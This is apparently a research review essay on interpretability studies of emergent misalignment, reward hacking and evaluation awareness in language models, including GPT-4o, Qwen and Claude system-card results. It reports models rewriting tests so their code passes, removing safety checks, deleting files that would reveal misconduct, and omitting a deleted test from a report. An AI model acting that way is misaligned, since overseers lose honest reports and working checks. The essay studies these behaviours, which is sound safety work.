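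This feature, which the researchers call "provocative", is most active in web text on emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, over-the-top language. It affects two very different behaviours, perhaps by controlling tone rather than an underlying motive, since a model that exaggerates could both threaten people and flatter them extravagantly.

### Rewarding wrong answers with RL

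All of these GPT-4o models learned by imitating written answers. To test whether RL has the same effect, Wang and colleagues used it to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a version of o3-mini without safety training. Another model graded their code and their advice about health, law and car maintenance, giving higher rewards to insecure code or inaccurate advice. In control runs, the grader rewarded secure code or accurate advice instead.

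The controls never became misaligned, but many of the models rewarded for bad answers did. Misalignment was much stronger in the models without safety training. In one run, the ordinary o3-mini was supposed to learn to give bad health advice, but it never earned high rewards or became misaligned. The models rewarded for bad answers also grew less coherent during training, so the researchers reported results from the last checkpoint that stayed within their limits on incoherence.

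This result is informative because a reward carries much less information than a written answer. A supervised model could pick up a malicious tone from the text it imitates, but these models had to produce the bad answers themselves and received only a score for inaccuracy. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

The chains of reasoning support the same conclusion. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned characters other than ChatGPT on many more prompts than the controls did. These characters included "AntiGPT", "DAN" (a well-known jailbreak character) and "bad boy persona". But this evidence comes from what the models wrote, not from their internal features. The paper reports no SAE results for o3-mini, and every result about the toxic persona feature comes from GPT-4o models trained by supervised fine-tuning.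 These experiments therefore don't show that RL strengthens a similar feature, though it may well do so.

### Cheating on tests

Developers rarely reward wrong answers on purpose, but reward hacking often happens by accident. A model hacks its reward when it earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, for example by changing the tests that check its code. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to do this on real programming problems. A weak grader overlooked the changes, and by the end of training the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

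Both models scored 0% on the 44 prompts, so cheating had not made the first model broadly malicious. But it was more likely than the copy to claim results from tools it couldn't use, and to remove safety checks when this helped it reach an objective. These behaviours are narrower than praising dictators, but they may matter more in a model that acts on its own.

The feature results come from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating. This model also scored 0% on the 44 prompts, although its toxic persona feature became more active, but less so than in the broadly misaligned models. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature increased oversight sabotage but not false claims about tools. A feature for characters deceiving one another was the second most effective at producing the false claims, and one for descriptions of crimes was the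 most effective at producing sabotage. Training on cheating therefore seems to affect several features that the model normally uses to process stories about wrongdoing.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking can also lead to broad misalignment under realistic training conditions, according to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Further alignment training made their model behave safely on chat-like prompts, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions over many steps. This may help explain why Wang's cheating models looked harmless on the 44 prompts. When MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents to break the model's association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the emergent misalignment disappeared. As with the insecure code presented as teaching material, the effect of training on bad behaviour seems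 to have depended on what the behaviour implied about the character producing it.

### Was the persona there first?

If these characters already exist before the harmful training, a researcher should be able to find one in advance. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already tuned for chat. Nadaf ran the model on the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the responses were identical, any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects (code, medicine, finance and extreme sports), Nadaf reduced these differences to a subspace, which consists of four directions and all their combinations.

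On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average. Random subspaces would overlap by 4 ÷ 5,120, or about 0.0008, because the stream has 5,120 dimensions. The persona subspace was therefore shared across these four subjects before any harmful training, so that training can't have created the sharing.

But the same analysis of writing style gave an even higher overlap between subjects, 0.801. A simple trait like formality looks much the same in medicine and in code, so a high overlap is weak evidence of a motive. The persona directions were mostly distinct from style, with an overlap of only 0.182.

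Nadaf then tested whether the persona subspace causes misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the figure was 0.0%, but removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model also caused misalignment, which rose with the strength of the intervention to as much as 45.4%. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so either the finished model could express the bad character in other ways or the later intervention was too weak.

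The 0.0% result is weaker evidence than it seems. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. A random subspace of this size also holds only about a thousandth of the activations' squared length, while the persona subspace probably holds much more. Nadaf didn't run a control that removed a subspace with an equal share.

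Nadaf suggests that the subspace represents the kind of author the model is imitating. On this view, bad advice is evidence of a reckless author, whom the model then imitates on other subjects too. The original experiment with insecure code fits this account well, but Nadaf's own version doesn't. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the same code labelled as educational. The predicted difference appeared only in a measure of the first training update, where it was small. Nadaf didn't examine the base model, so it is also unclear whether the subspace came from pretraining or chat tuning.

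Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such features back to the kind of text they might have come from. For four open models, they compared copies trained on harmful advice with copies trained on good advice about the same subject, so that features for the subject itself, such as medicine, would cancel out. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers picked 126 whose descriptions suggested things like jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, and used them to steer the copies trained on good advice.

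About a fifth of the 126 features caused misalignment. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, which made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. As a control, the researchers also steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that had changed most. Average misalignment rates were 0.2% or less with these features and 2–5% with the chosen ones, so strongly changed features don't generally cause misalignment. The size of a feature's increase again did not predict its effect.

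The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political or sarcastic writing on many subjects. When they fine-tuned models on versions of these documents that kept the original content, misalignment never exceeded 5%, even in runs where many answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same documents made about 10% of the models' answers misaligned, while most of the rest stayed coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect.

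Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one, which is one possible explanation for these results. Training on villainous answers to a user's questions teaches the model that the assistant is a villain, whereas training on web stories about villains doesn't. The same might be true of RL on wrong answers, because the assistant gives every rewarded answer.

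### A stable direction with a changing use

In the studies above, every measurement of a persona inside a model came from supervised fine-tuning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) looked inside models as they learned to cheat during RL. They trained two small chat models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with GRPO. In one version, the models could rewrite the function that tested their code, though nobody told them to. At first they often replaced the tests with ones that their own code still failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, but many were too hard. After about 25 steps they returned to cheating, now replacing the tests with statements that always passed.

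Wu and Tang wanted to know whether the models represented this as taking a shortcut, as deceiving someone or as being evaluated. For each concept they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. In one shortcut pair, a speaker whose employer counts closed support tickets plans to close them without fixing anything, while in the other sentence the speaker plans to fix the problem properly. The researchers used 60 of the pairs to compute a direction:

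d = average of (activation for the first sentence − activation for the second)

The directions correctly sorted all 20 remaining pairs, which served as a check. The researchers computed the directions separately in the original model, in a model after ordinary RL and in a model after RL with access to the tests. For all three concepts, the directions after RL had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original ones.

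How strongly the models used the shortcut direction was another matter. For each answer, Wu and Tang computed the score

s = h·d

where h is the activation they recorded for that answer. The average shortcut score stayed level during ordinary RL but rose substantially in the models that learned to cheat. It was higher for a cheating answer than for an honest one about 97% of the time, compared with 51–57% for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The scores for deception and evaluation awareness followed cheating much less closely.

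The cosine and the score can behave so differently because the cosine compares the shortcut direction before and after RL, while the score measures how far activations on coding problems extend along it. Suppose the direction has length 1 and doesn't change, and these activations extend 0.5 along it before RL and 2.0 afterwards. The cosine similarity is still 1, but the model uses the direction four times as strongly. The cosine comes from activations on sentences that the researchers wrote, so it describes how the model represents the idea of a shortcut when it reads about one. It would also be 1 if the model had stopped using the direction on coding problems altogether.

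The score doesn't show what the direction does, because later layers might respond to it differently after RL, as the distilled Llama model did to the backtracking direction. High stability is also unsurprising when the models are given identical sentences, and a direction for an unrelated concept such as cats might have been just as stable. So a cosine of 0.99 is good evidence that RL left the model's representation of a shortcut in place, but it doesn't show whether the model became more likely to take one.

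The rising score could reflect such an inclination, or only what the model has written. If the activation comes from an answer that has already replaced the tests, the direction may represent the cheating rather than cause it. According to the paper's section on preventing cheating, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, which would be more interesting because the model would not yet have written anything. That description is probably a mistake, because all 16 answers to a prompt would then have the same score, and the method depends on differences between them.

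Removing the direction while the models generated answers cut the rate of cheating from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama, which is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. However, the reported comparison lacks a random-direction control, and most of the cheating continued, so the models had other ways to produce it. Lowering the reward of answers with high shortcut scores worked better, cutting cheating to 24.9% in Phi and 15.1% in Llama. This shows that the score is useful for detecting cheating, but not that it measures a motive, because any good detector of cheating would be useful here.

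### Is a persona a goal?

A persona is arguably a goal, or close to one. A single direction can change what a model recommends on subjects its training didn't cover, and the changes have a common theme. Vetter and colleagues note that most of the features that induced misalignment involve pursuing power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles. In Nadaf's experiment, the injected persona caused up to 45% of the model's answers to be misaligned, while at least 98% stayed coherent. That looks a little like changing the contents of a goal slot and leaving the rest of the system alone. A consistently villainous persona might also count as an example of Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness.

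On the other reading, a persona is a way of talking. The toxic persona feature makes a model sound like a villain, and villains in stories say they want to rule the world. A model can write such lines because they suit the character, without preferring any outcome or being able to plan for one. Most of the evidence also comes from single replies to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, which prompt statements about power but never require the model to pursue it. The features often concern sarcasm, fiction or provocation, and different features produce different misbehaviour.

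I think the evidence favours the second reading for the GPT-4o features, although less clearly for the cheating models.

After 35 short training steps on correct health advice, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. This doesn't settle whether the model had a goal, since a shallow goal might be just as easy to remove. But a scheming model would have good reason to answer the 44 prompts politely, and these models did the opposite. The cheating models are harder to explain as a matter of tone, because they sounded normal on those prompts and still removed safety checks when that served an objective.

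A misaligned model may also have no coherent character to interpret. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently, based on how models answered moral questionnaires in different roles. If so, a misaligned model's statements about power would be even weaker evidence of a goal, because they might not stay consistent across conversations.

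A more direct test would be to steer a model with the toxic persona feature and give it a long task in which it could gain control of a system only by staying quiet and polite. A model that was merely imitating a villain would probably give itself away with threats and boasts. One that was pursuing control should avoid them when they got in the way, and should do so on several kinds of task.

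## Claude models: what grew during post-training

The comparisons above mostly used small open models, or copies of larger models that researchers had altered for an experiment. Anthropic can compare snapshots of the Claude models it sells, which have gone through many kinds of training. It publishes some results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and first did so in 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that comparison, several features grew on more than one set of prompts, and the one that grew most widely responds to fake things. That feature looks more like a judgement about the situation than a goal, although a scheming model would need to make the same judgement.

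### Six lists of growing features

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. It then applied this SAE to an early post-training snapshot and to the final model. For each set of prompts, the researchers ranked the features by

growth = average activation per token in the final model − average activation per token in the early snapshot

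Each of the six published lists contains ten features. Four of the lists come from tests of misalignment. In the "synthetic honeypots", the model works as an agent and has some motive to misbehave. The other three tests involve blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. The fifth list comes from a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the sixth from ordinary chat questions that served largely as a control. The table shows the rank of every label that appears on more than one list.

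| Feature label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes | Sycophancy | Random chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Word fragments and partial tokens | 3 | – | 5 | – | – | – |
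| Structured document formatting | 4 | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| Harmful "how to" requests | 5 | – | – | 2 | – | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | – | – |
| Personal storytelling in chats | – | 9 | – | 7 | – | – |
| Beginning of human prompts | – | – | – | – | 3 | 1 |
| Colon in "Human:" | – | – | – | – | 5 | 2 |

"Fake or suspicious content" is on all four misalignment lists. It activates on false statements and made-up terms, and it promotes words such as "fraud". The lists for honeypots and research sabotage share five of their fifteen distinct labels, but no label appears on both a misalignment list and either of the other two lists. Anthropic found very little change on pretraining-style documents, so these features didn't just become more active on all text.

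By this count, the features that grew are shared across the misalignment tests but not across tasks in general. However, three of the five labels common to honeypots and research sabotage are about formatting or word fragments. Both tests probably contain long prompts full of documents and tool descriptions, so similar inputs could explain much of the overlap.

The labels also don't reliably show which features are the same. A language model wrote most of them, and researchers replaced some by hand. Two different features could receive the same label, which would exaggerate the overlap, or one concept could be split between two features with different labels, which would hide some of the overlap. For example, the random-chat list has separate entries for the colon in "Human:" and for colons after "H:" or "Human:". Anthropic gives the index numbers of only seven features, so readers can't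 match most of the entries by number.

Some labels are also hard to understand. The feature labeled as sexual roleplay grew more than any other on the financial-crimes test and appears on two other lists, but Anthropic doesn't explain why. Perhaps it responds to roleplay of any kind, which would fit the growth of features for fake and fictional content.

All four misalignment sets look like tests, and the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. A feature for fake content that grows on these invented scenarios may therefore be reacting correctly. The random chat questions are a poor control because they differ from the tests in format as well as realism. Real office work with similar emails and tools would be a better one. If the feature had grown as much on that work, the model would seem to have become more likely to treat content as fake in general.

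The honeypot result is still the most informative of the four because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything. For the other three sets, they also measured activations on the model's answers, so a feature could have grown just because the final model more often wrote that the scenario was fake.

Some features became less active on the honeypots, notably one for "mystical"-sounding and often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that post-training suppressed misaligned personas, which would fit OpenAI's finding that such features can cause misalignment. But Anthropic doesn't report steering with these two features, so the evidence is only correlational.

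### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

Over the course of training, Sonnet 4.5 increasingly said that it was being tested. Anthropic looked for weaker signs of the same tendency with logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models. At each step, the researchers adjusted the score (or logit) of every possible next token:

amplified score = final model's score + α × (final model's score − earlier model's score)

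Suppose the earlier model calls a scenario a test 5% of the time and the final model does so 20% of the time. If this is a single choice between two tokens, the odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. Setting α to 1 applies that factor again, so the amplified model calls the scenario a test about 54% of the time.

On the honeypots, amplification made such remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one scenario, an AI system could alter files to protect its own position. The unamplified Sonnet 4.5 analysed this as an ordinary business problem, but the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore represent a scenario as a test without mentioning this in its answer.

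To find out whether this affects behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were SAE features, including four that had grown during training. The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then pushed the model's activations away from each direction at every token.

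With none of the 14 directions suppressed, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypots and wrote more than 80% of the time that it was being tested. Suppressing any of the directions made it write this less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, on at most 8–9% of the prompts. In one case, the model deleted files that would have revealed its own misconduct.

Suppressing ten random SAE features with the same strength as the chosen ones reduced the remarks by less and caused no misaligned actions in about 1,000 attempts. A disturbance of this size therefore doesn't generally make the model misbehave. The control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because the researchers didn't match the strength of those directions to that of the SAE features.

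The effect also depended on the test. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few, but on the financial-crimes test they stayed at zero. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature led to several kinds of bad behaviour, more than suppressing random features did. For example, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

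This feature therefore comes closer than most to meeting the requirements for a feature shared across tasks, because it grew on four tests and suppressing it changed behaviour in a further setting. When it was suppressed, though, the model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with a leading scenario, and didn't start pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. If so, the feature affects when the model applies its principles, and we can learn little from it about what they are.

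The researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which said less often that it was being tested and occasionally misbehaved even without intervention. Suppressing the directions increased its misaligned actions more than it had the final model's, in some cases above the rate of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11% on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in other ways.

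The comparison isn't entirely fair. Suppose the earlier snapshot represents the scenario as fake with a strength of 2 and the final model with a strength of 5. Subtracting 3 from both would more than remove the representation from the earlier snapshot but leave a strength of 2 in the final model. Some of the final model's resistance might therefore come from recognising tests more strongly. A fairer comparison would adjust the amount subtracted from each until both had equally little of the representation left.

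Anthropic found no deception or secrecy features among those that changed, and no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, but it calls the experiments "far from airtight". The published lists stop at ten features, so a deception feature could have grown by a smaller amount without appearing. A rarely active feature would also rank low, even if it were decisive when active, because the ranking averages over every token. The dictionary could also have missed a feature that formed late in training, because it was frozen.

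The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially better than earlier models at telling tests from real use when asked directly. Partly for this reason, Anthropic thinks the ability may have existed near the start of post-training and become more prominent later. This would be another case of training strengthening a feature the model already had.

### Later models, other features

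The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 don't clearly show any of the same features growing in both models, although they include only selected examples, not complete lists. One might expect some overlap if post-training gave every Claude model the same objective.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic again compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. A feature for narrative storytelling had the second-largest increase on the blackmail and crime tests and the eighth-largest on research sabotage. On a test that asks the model to help deceive users, the second- and third-largest increases were in features for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. The model may have learned to treat requests to deceive users as a similar kind of attack.

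Anthropic says the significance of the storytelling result is unclear, but suggests that the model may increasingly have represented the tests as stories or roleplay. That would resemble the growth of features for fake content in Sonnet 4.5. However, two features became less active on the blackmail test, one for harmful content in quoted requests and one for refusing harmful instructions. If the model represents a blackmail scenario as a story, it may no longer represent it as something to refuse. A reader who saw only the decline in the refusal feature might wrongly conclude that the model had become less safe.

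Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a different pattern again. Features for science-fiction AIs became less active on the misalignment tests. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy grew in training environments and tests that reward the model for admitting what it doesn't know. Features for scepticism about the supernatural grew on sycophancy tests. These changes look specific to what each kind of training was meant to teach. Anthropic saw no particularly worrying pattern.

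One feature, for spiritual and metaphysical content, grew significantly on a broad range of tests. Growth on many kinds of prompt isn't enough to identify an objective, though by that measure alone this feature would be one of the best candidates in any Claude model. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 for spiritual behaviour, such as unprompted prayers or proclamations about the cosmos. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different comparisons, but they give no reason to think that Anthropic had trained a model with a spiritual mission. Anthropic doesn't explain the feature's growth or report any steering with it.

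For Opus 4.6, the researchers repeated the suppression experiment with directions from paired prompts. Only one of these directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits when suppressed, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. On the blackmail, sabotage and crime tests, misaligned actions stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

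They then checked whether the intervention had worked, using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With suppression, Opus 4.6 almost never said it was being tested on the blackmail test, but its activations still often indicated that it recognised the test. So the near-zero rates don't show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

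### Watching features during RL

The rankings compare snapshots, so they don't show what a feature does during training. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of features on some of the transcripts the model produced during RL. Features for deception and recognising tests didn't become substantially more active.

A feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" grew substantially early in post-training. It was active on tool calls, formatting, apparently random parts of images and some words in the sentence "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic." Most of these contexts have nothing to do with loyalty, so labeling the feature "loyalty" could mislead readers into thinking that the model pursues loyalty as a goal across many tasks.

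The second feature represents goal-directed AI and instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things such as power. It was very often active on a prompt that encouraged the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. The feature might activate because the model understood the prompt, whether or not it adopted that aim. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether the feature affects behaviour.

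Anthropic estimates that a feature for panic and anxiety was active on about 0.5% of RL episodes during the training of Opus 4.6. Some of these episodes involved "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. In one geometry problem, it repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but wrote 48. RL had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers traced the model's answer back through the network, they found a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem.

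This is unusually direct evidence of what RL changed in a Claude model, because the mistake in the answer key explains why the model would learn something false. Through the reward, the model learned an answer to just one problem, and that answer conflicted with its general ability to do the calculation.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic monitored that model's RL on a larger scale. The researchers chose concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and found SAE features for them. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

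The sorting matters because many ordinary transcripts pass this threshold. If Anthropic had monitored 30 unrelated features, and the RL transcripts resembled the reference set, about 26% of the RL transcripts would have passed it for at least one feature (1 − 0.99³⁰). A deception feature might also be active just because the model is reading about deception, and the researchers removed groups of that kind.

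During monitoring, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its files for the criteria that would determine its score. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active when the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them. Emptying them solved the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding this could teach the model to do things it represents as wrong. The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never trained the model directly on the activations.

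These examples show what was active during RL, but not whether RL made it grow. The researchers tested this separately with transcripts in which the trained model was about to do something it shouldn't. They had the pretrained model and the final model each continue from that point. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but concealed things and took destructive actions slightly less often.

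They then tried to explain these differences with features, and largely failed. They found no clear correlation between how much a feature grew during post-training and how much steering with it affected behaviour. A feature's effect also often changed during post-training, so its growth alone couldn't explain a change in the model's actions. These findings are a serious problem for the lists from Sonnet 4.5 and its successors, which rank features by growth.

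In one steering experiment, amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model stop hunting for credentials (passwords and access keys), because it recognised the danger and refused. Suppressing the feature also stopped the hunting, because the model never considered looking for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. If post-training had made this feature more active, the model could have become safer or more dangerous, depending on how active the feature was beforehand.

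Searching the training data worked better. For some unwanted behaviours, the researchers found examples there by looking for the same phrases or commands. They suggest that at least some of the changes can be explained in terms of training that rewarded closely related behaviour, "rather than in terms of more general, abstract internal mechanisms".

This supports, though not strongly, the view that training produces a collection of habits. A text search can find a specific cause but not a general one, and a general mechanism might be missing from the dictionary or lie in another layer. One sign of a broader change was that directions for character traits such as caution and perfectionism were more active in the final model than in the pretrained one on the same text. Steering with them made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. The increased activity and the steering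 effects were consistent in this case, though the researchers tested this only on coding work.

### Awareness of a grader

Every RL task has a grader of some kind, so RL could plausibly teach "do whatever the grader will reward" as an objective across many tasks. The evidence that Claude models represent a grader comes mostly from a different tool, the activation verbaliser, which is a model that describes activations in words. Anthropic used one on Mythos Preview. Its descriptions can include invented details, but Anthropic trusts them more when the same idea recurs at many tokens.

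In one transcript, the model had to make five tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The model never wrote about grading, but the verbaliser described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens. This isn't very surprising, because the prompt had explained how the model would earn its reward. Anthropic calls such unwritten thoughts rare and didn't test whether they affected the model's actions.

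The SAE contained features for breaking rules but apparently none for a grader. Anthropic suspects the SAE was too small to include one. If so, ranking its features couldn't have revealed this candidate objective, however much it had grown.

The verbaliser also provided a comparison with real use, which the Sonnet 4.5 rankings lacked. In automated audits with no open mention of testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, usually unspoken. In Anthropic's coding sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) did. The model's recognition of tests therefore seems to depend on the situation, although the audits were more dramatic than ordinary coding.

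By September 2026, the emphasis had moved from ranking features to investigating individual transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a Claude-based investigator that examined transcripts monitoring had flagged as concerning. The investigator used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. Anthropic had used the same approach for Claude Opus 5 in July. The 5.1 card does not rank the features that grew during training.

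One pattern the investigator found was, again, behaving as if a hidden grader were checking the work. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, the model responded well to a user who had become heavily dependent on it, directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example".

Together with the deleted test, this suggests that Claude models can represent a grader in both coding and emotional support, which would be more interesting than a common response to JSON. But the two cases come from different models, and Anthropic chose them as examples. Anthropic doesn't say how often the same representation appears before RL, or whether removing it would change the model's answers. Mythos 5.1's activations came from an early snapshot, so the finding can't show what later training added.

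### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these comparisons, because Anthropic hasn't released the models' weights, their intermediate snapshots or the SAEs. External testers such as the UK AI Security Institute have examined some models before release, but the results Anthropic published from them for Opus 4.5 concern behaviour. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research institute Simula, reviews the card and compares it with earlier ones to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. It does not aim to evaluate the models.

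Outsiders also can't tell which changes came from RL. Anthropic doesn't say what training took place between the "early" and final snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, and post-training can include several methods. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic began with supervised learning on reasoning written by earlier Claude models and also used RL with human and AI feedback. A feature might therefore grow between two such snapshots because the model learned to imitate its predecessors.

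Each card also describes a single training run, so readers can't see how much the lists would change if Anthropic trained the same model again. Chen and colleagues' repeated runs suggest the lists might change a good deal.

Each top-ten list shows only about one in 100,000 of the dictionary's features, judging by the highest index number Anthropic gives for a Sonnet 4.5 feature, 1,016,802. None of the six lists covers ordinary coding, mathematics or tool use, the tasks on which developers now use RL most heavily. Anthropic could test whether the same features grow on all these tasks by applying the SAE to transcripts of each kind and publishing the index numbers and growth of the top thousand features.

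## Do features shared across tasks amount to a shared goal?

Few of the studies above tracked the same features across several kinds of task, and fewer still tested how removing those features affected each task. The table lists the main comparisons, and its last column shows what the researchers used to judge whether an effect was specific to their chosen features.

| Study | Model and training | Dictionary | Tasks | Sharing across tasks | Causal test | Control |
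| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | BLOOM-1B, pretraining | L1 crosscoder | Grammar in six languages | Overlap rose late in training | Estimated ablation | Earlier checkpoints |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, chat tuning | BatchTopK crosscoder | General chats | Not measured | Adding features to the base model | Lower-ranked features |
| *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* | Two Qwen models, RL on mathematics | L1 crosscoder | Five question-answering tests | 50 and 16 features on all five | Removal and amplification | No random features reported |
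| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL on mathematics | One SAE for all checkpoints | Mathematics, logic, science | Arithmetic features also active on logic | Removal hurt only arithmetic | Random and formatting features |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, joint RL | None (whole blocks) | Mathematics, code, logic | High for activity, lower for influence | Estimated from gradients | Random matrices |
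| Shportko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, RL on tool use | Crosscoder with reserved features | Tool use | Not measured | Amplification raised tool calls | No random features reported |
| Fujisawa and Kondo | Qwen3-4B, RL on mathematics | Crosscoder | Mathematics | Not measured | Removal had no detectable special effect | Random features |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, separate RL runs | Frozen SAE | Mathematics, code | Common features kept in both | None | Same text before and after |
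| Venhoff and colleagues | Nine reasoning models | Very small SAEs | Mathematics | Not measured | Steering the base model | Random vectors and timing |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, trained on wrong answers | Frozen SAE | Nine subjects | One persona feature grew in all | Steering both ways | Training on correct answers |
| Wu and Tang | Two small models, RL with open tests | Directions from paired sentences | Coding | Not measured | Removal reduced cheating | No random direction reported |
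| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training | Frozen SAE | Six sets of prompts | One feature grew on four | Suppression | Random features |

Five of the twelve comparisons did not measure whether features were shared across tasks. Most of the others found features that were active, or grew, on several tasks, which is weaker evidence of a shared goal than features that affect behaviour on several tasks. Du and colleagues give the clearest example of the difference. Removing their arithmetic features lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. The same features were active on logic puzzles, but removing them left accuracy essentially unchanged.

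### Other explanations for sharing

A feature can grow on several kinds of task, and even affect behaviour on all of them, without representing anything the model pursues.

Tasks may share features because they require the same form of answer. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on the everyday-knowledge test before RL, about what guessing among five options would give. After RL on mathematics, it scored 50.5%. Mathematics problems contain few facts about everyday life, so the base model probably knew many of the answers but failed to give them in the expected form. The larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% after. The search still found features that seemed to help this model on the test, because it covered only questions the model got right only after RL.

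Du and colleagues found that putting worked examples in the prompt can produce much of the accuracy gain that RL does. The examples raised a base model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after RL. On harder problems, they produced only about a third of RL's gain. The features that responded to the examples also tended to be the ones that RL changed (correlation 0.46). A few examples can show a model what an answer should look like but can hardly give it a lasting objective.

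Features shared across tasks may also reflect general skills. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied the base version of Gemma-2 2B, which had no RL. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy the word that had followed it. In another, it had to learn from the prompt which words went with which label. They looked for features that were active on at least 90% of each task's examples. In one of their dictionaries, five features met this threshold for copying and nine for labelling, and the overlap works out to four features.

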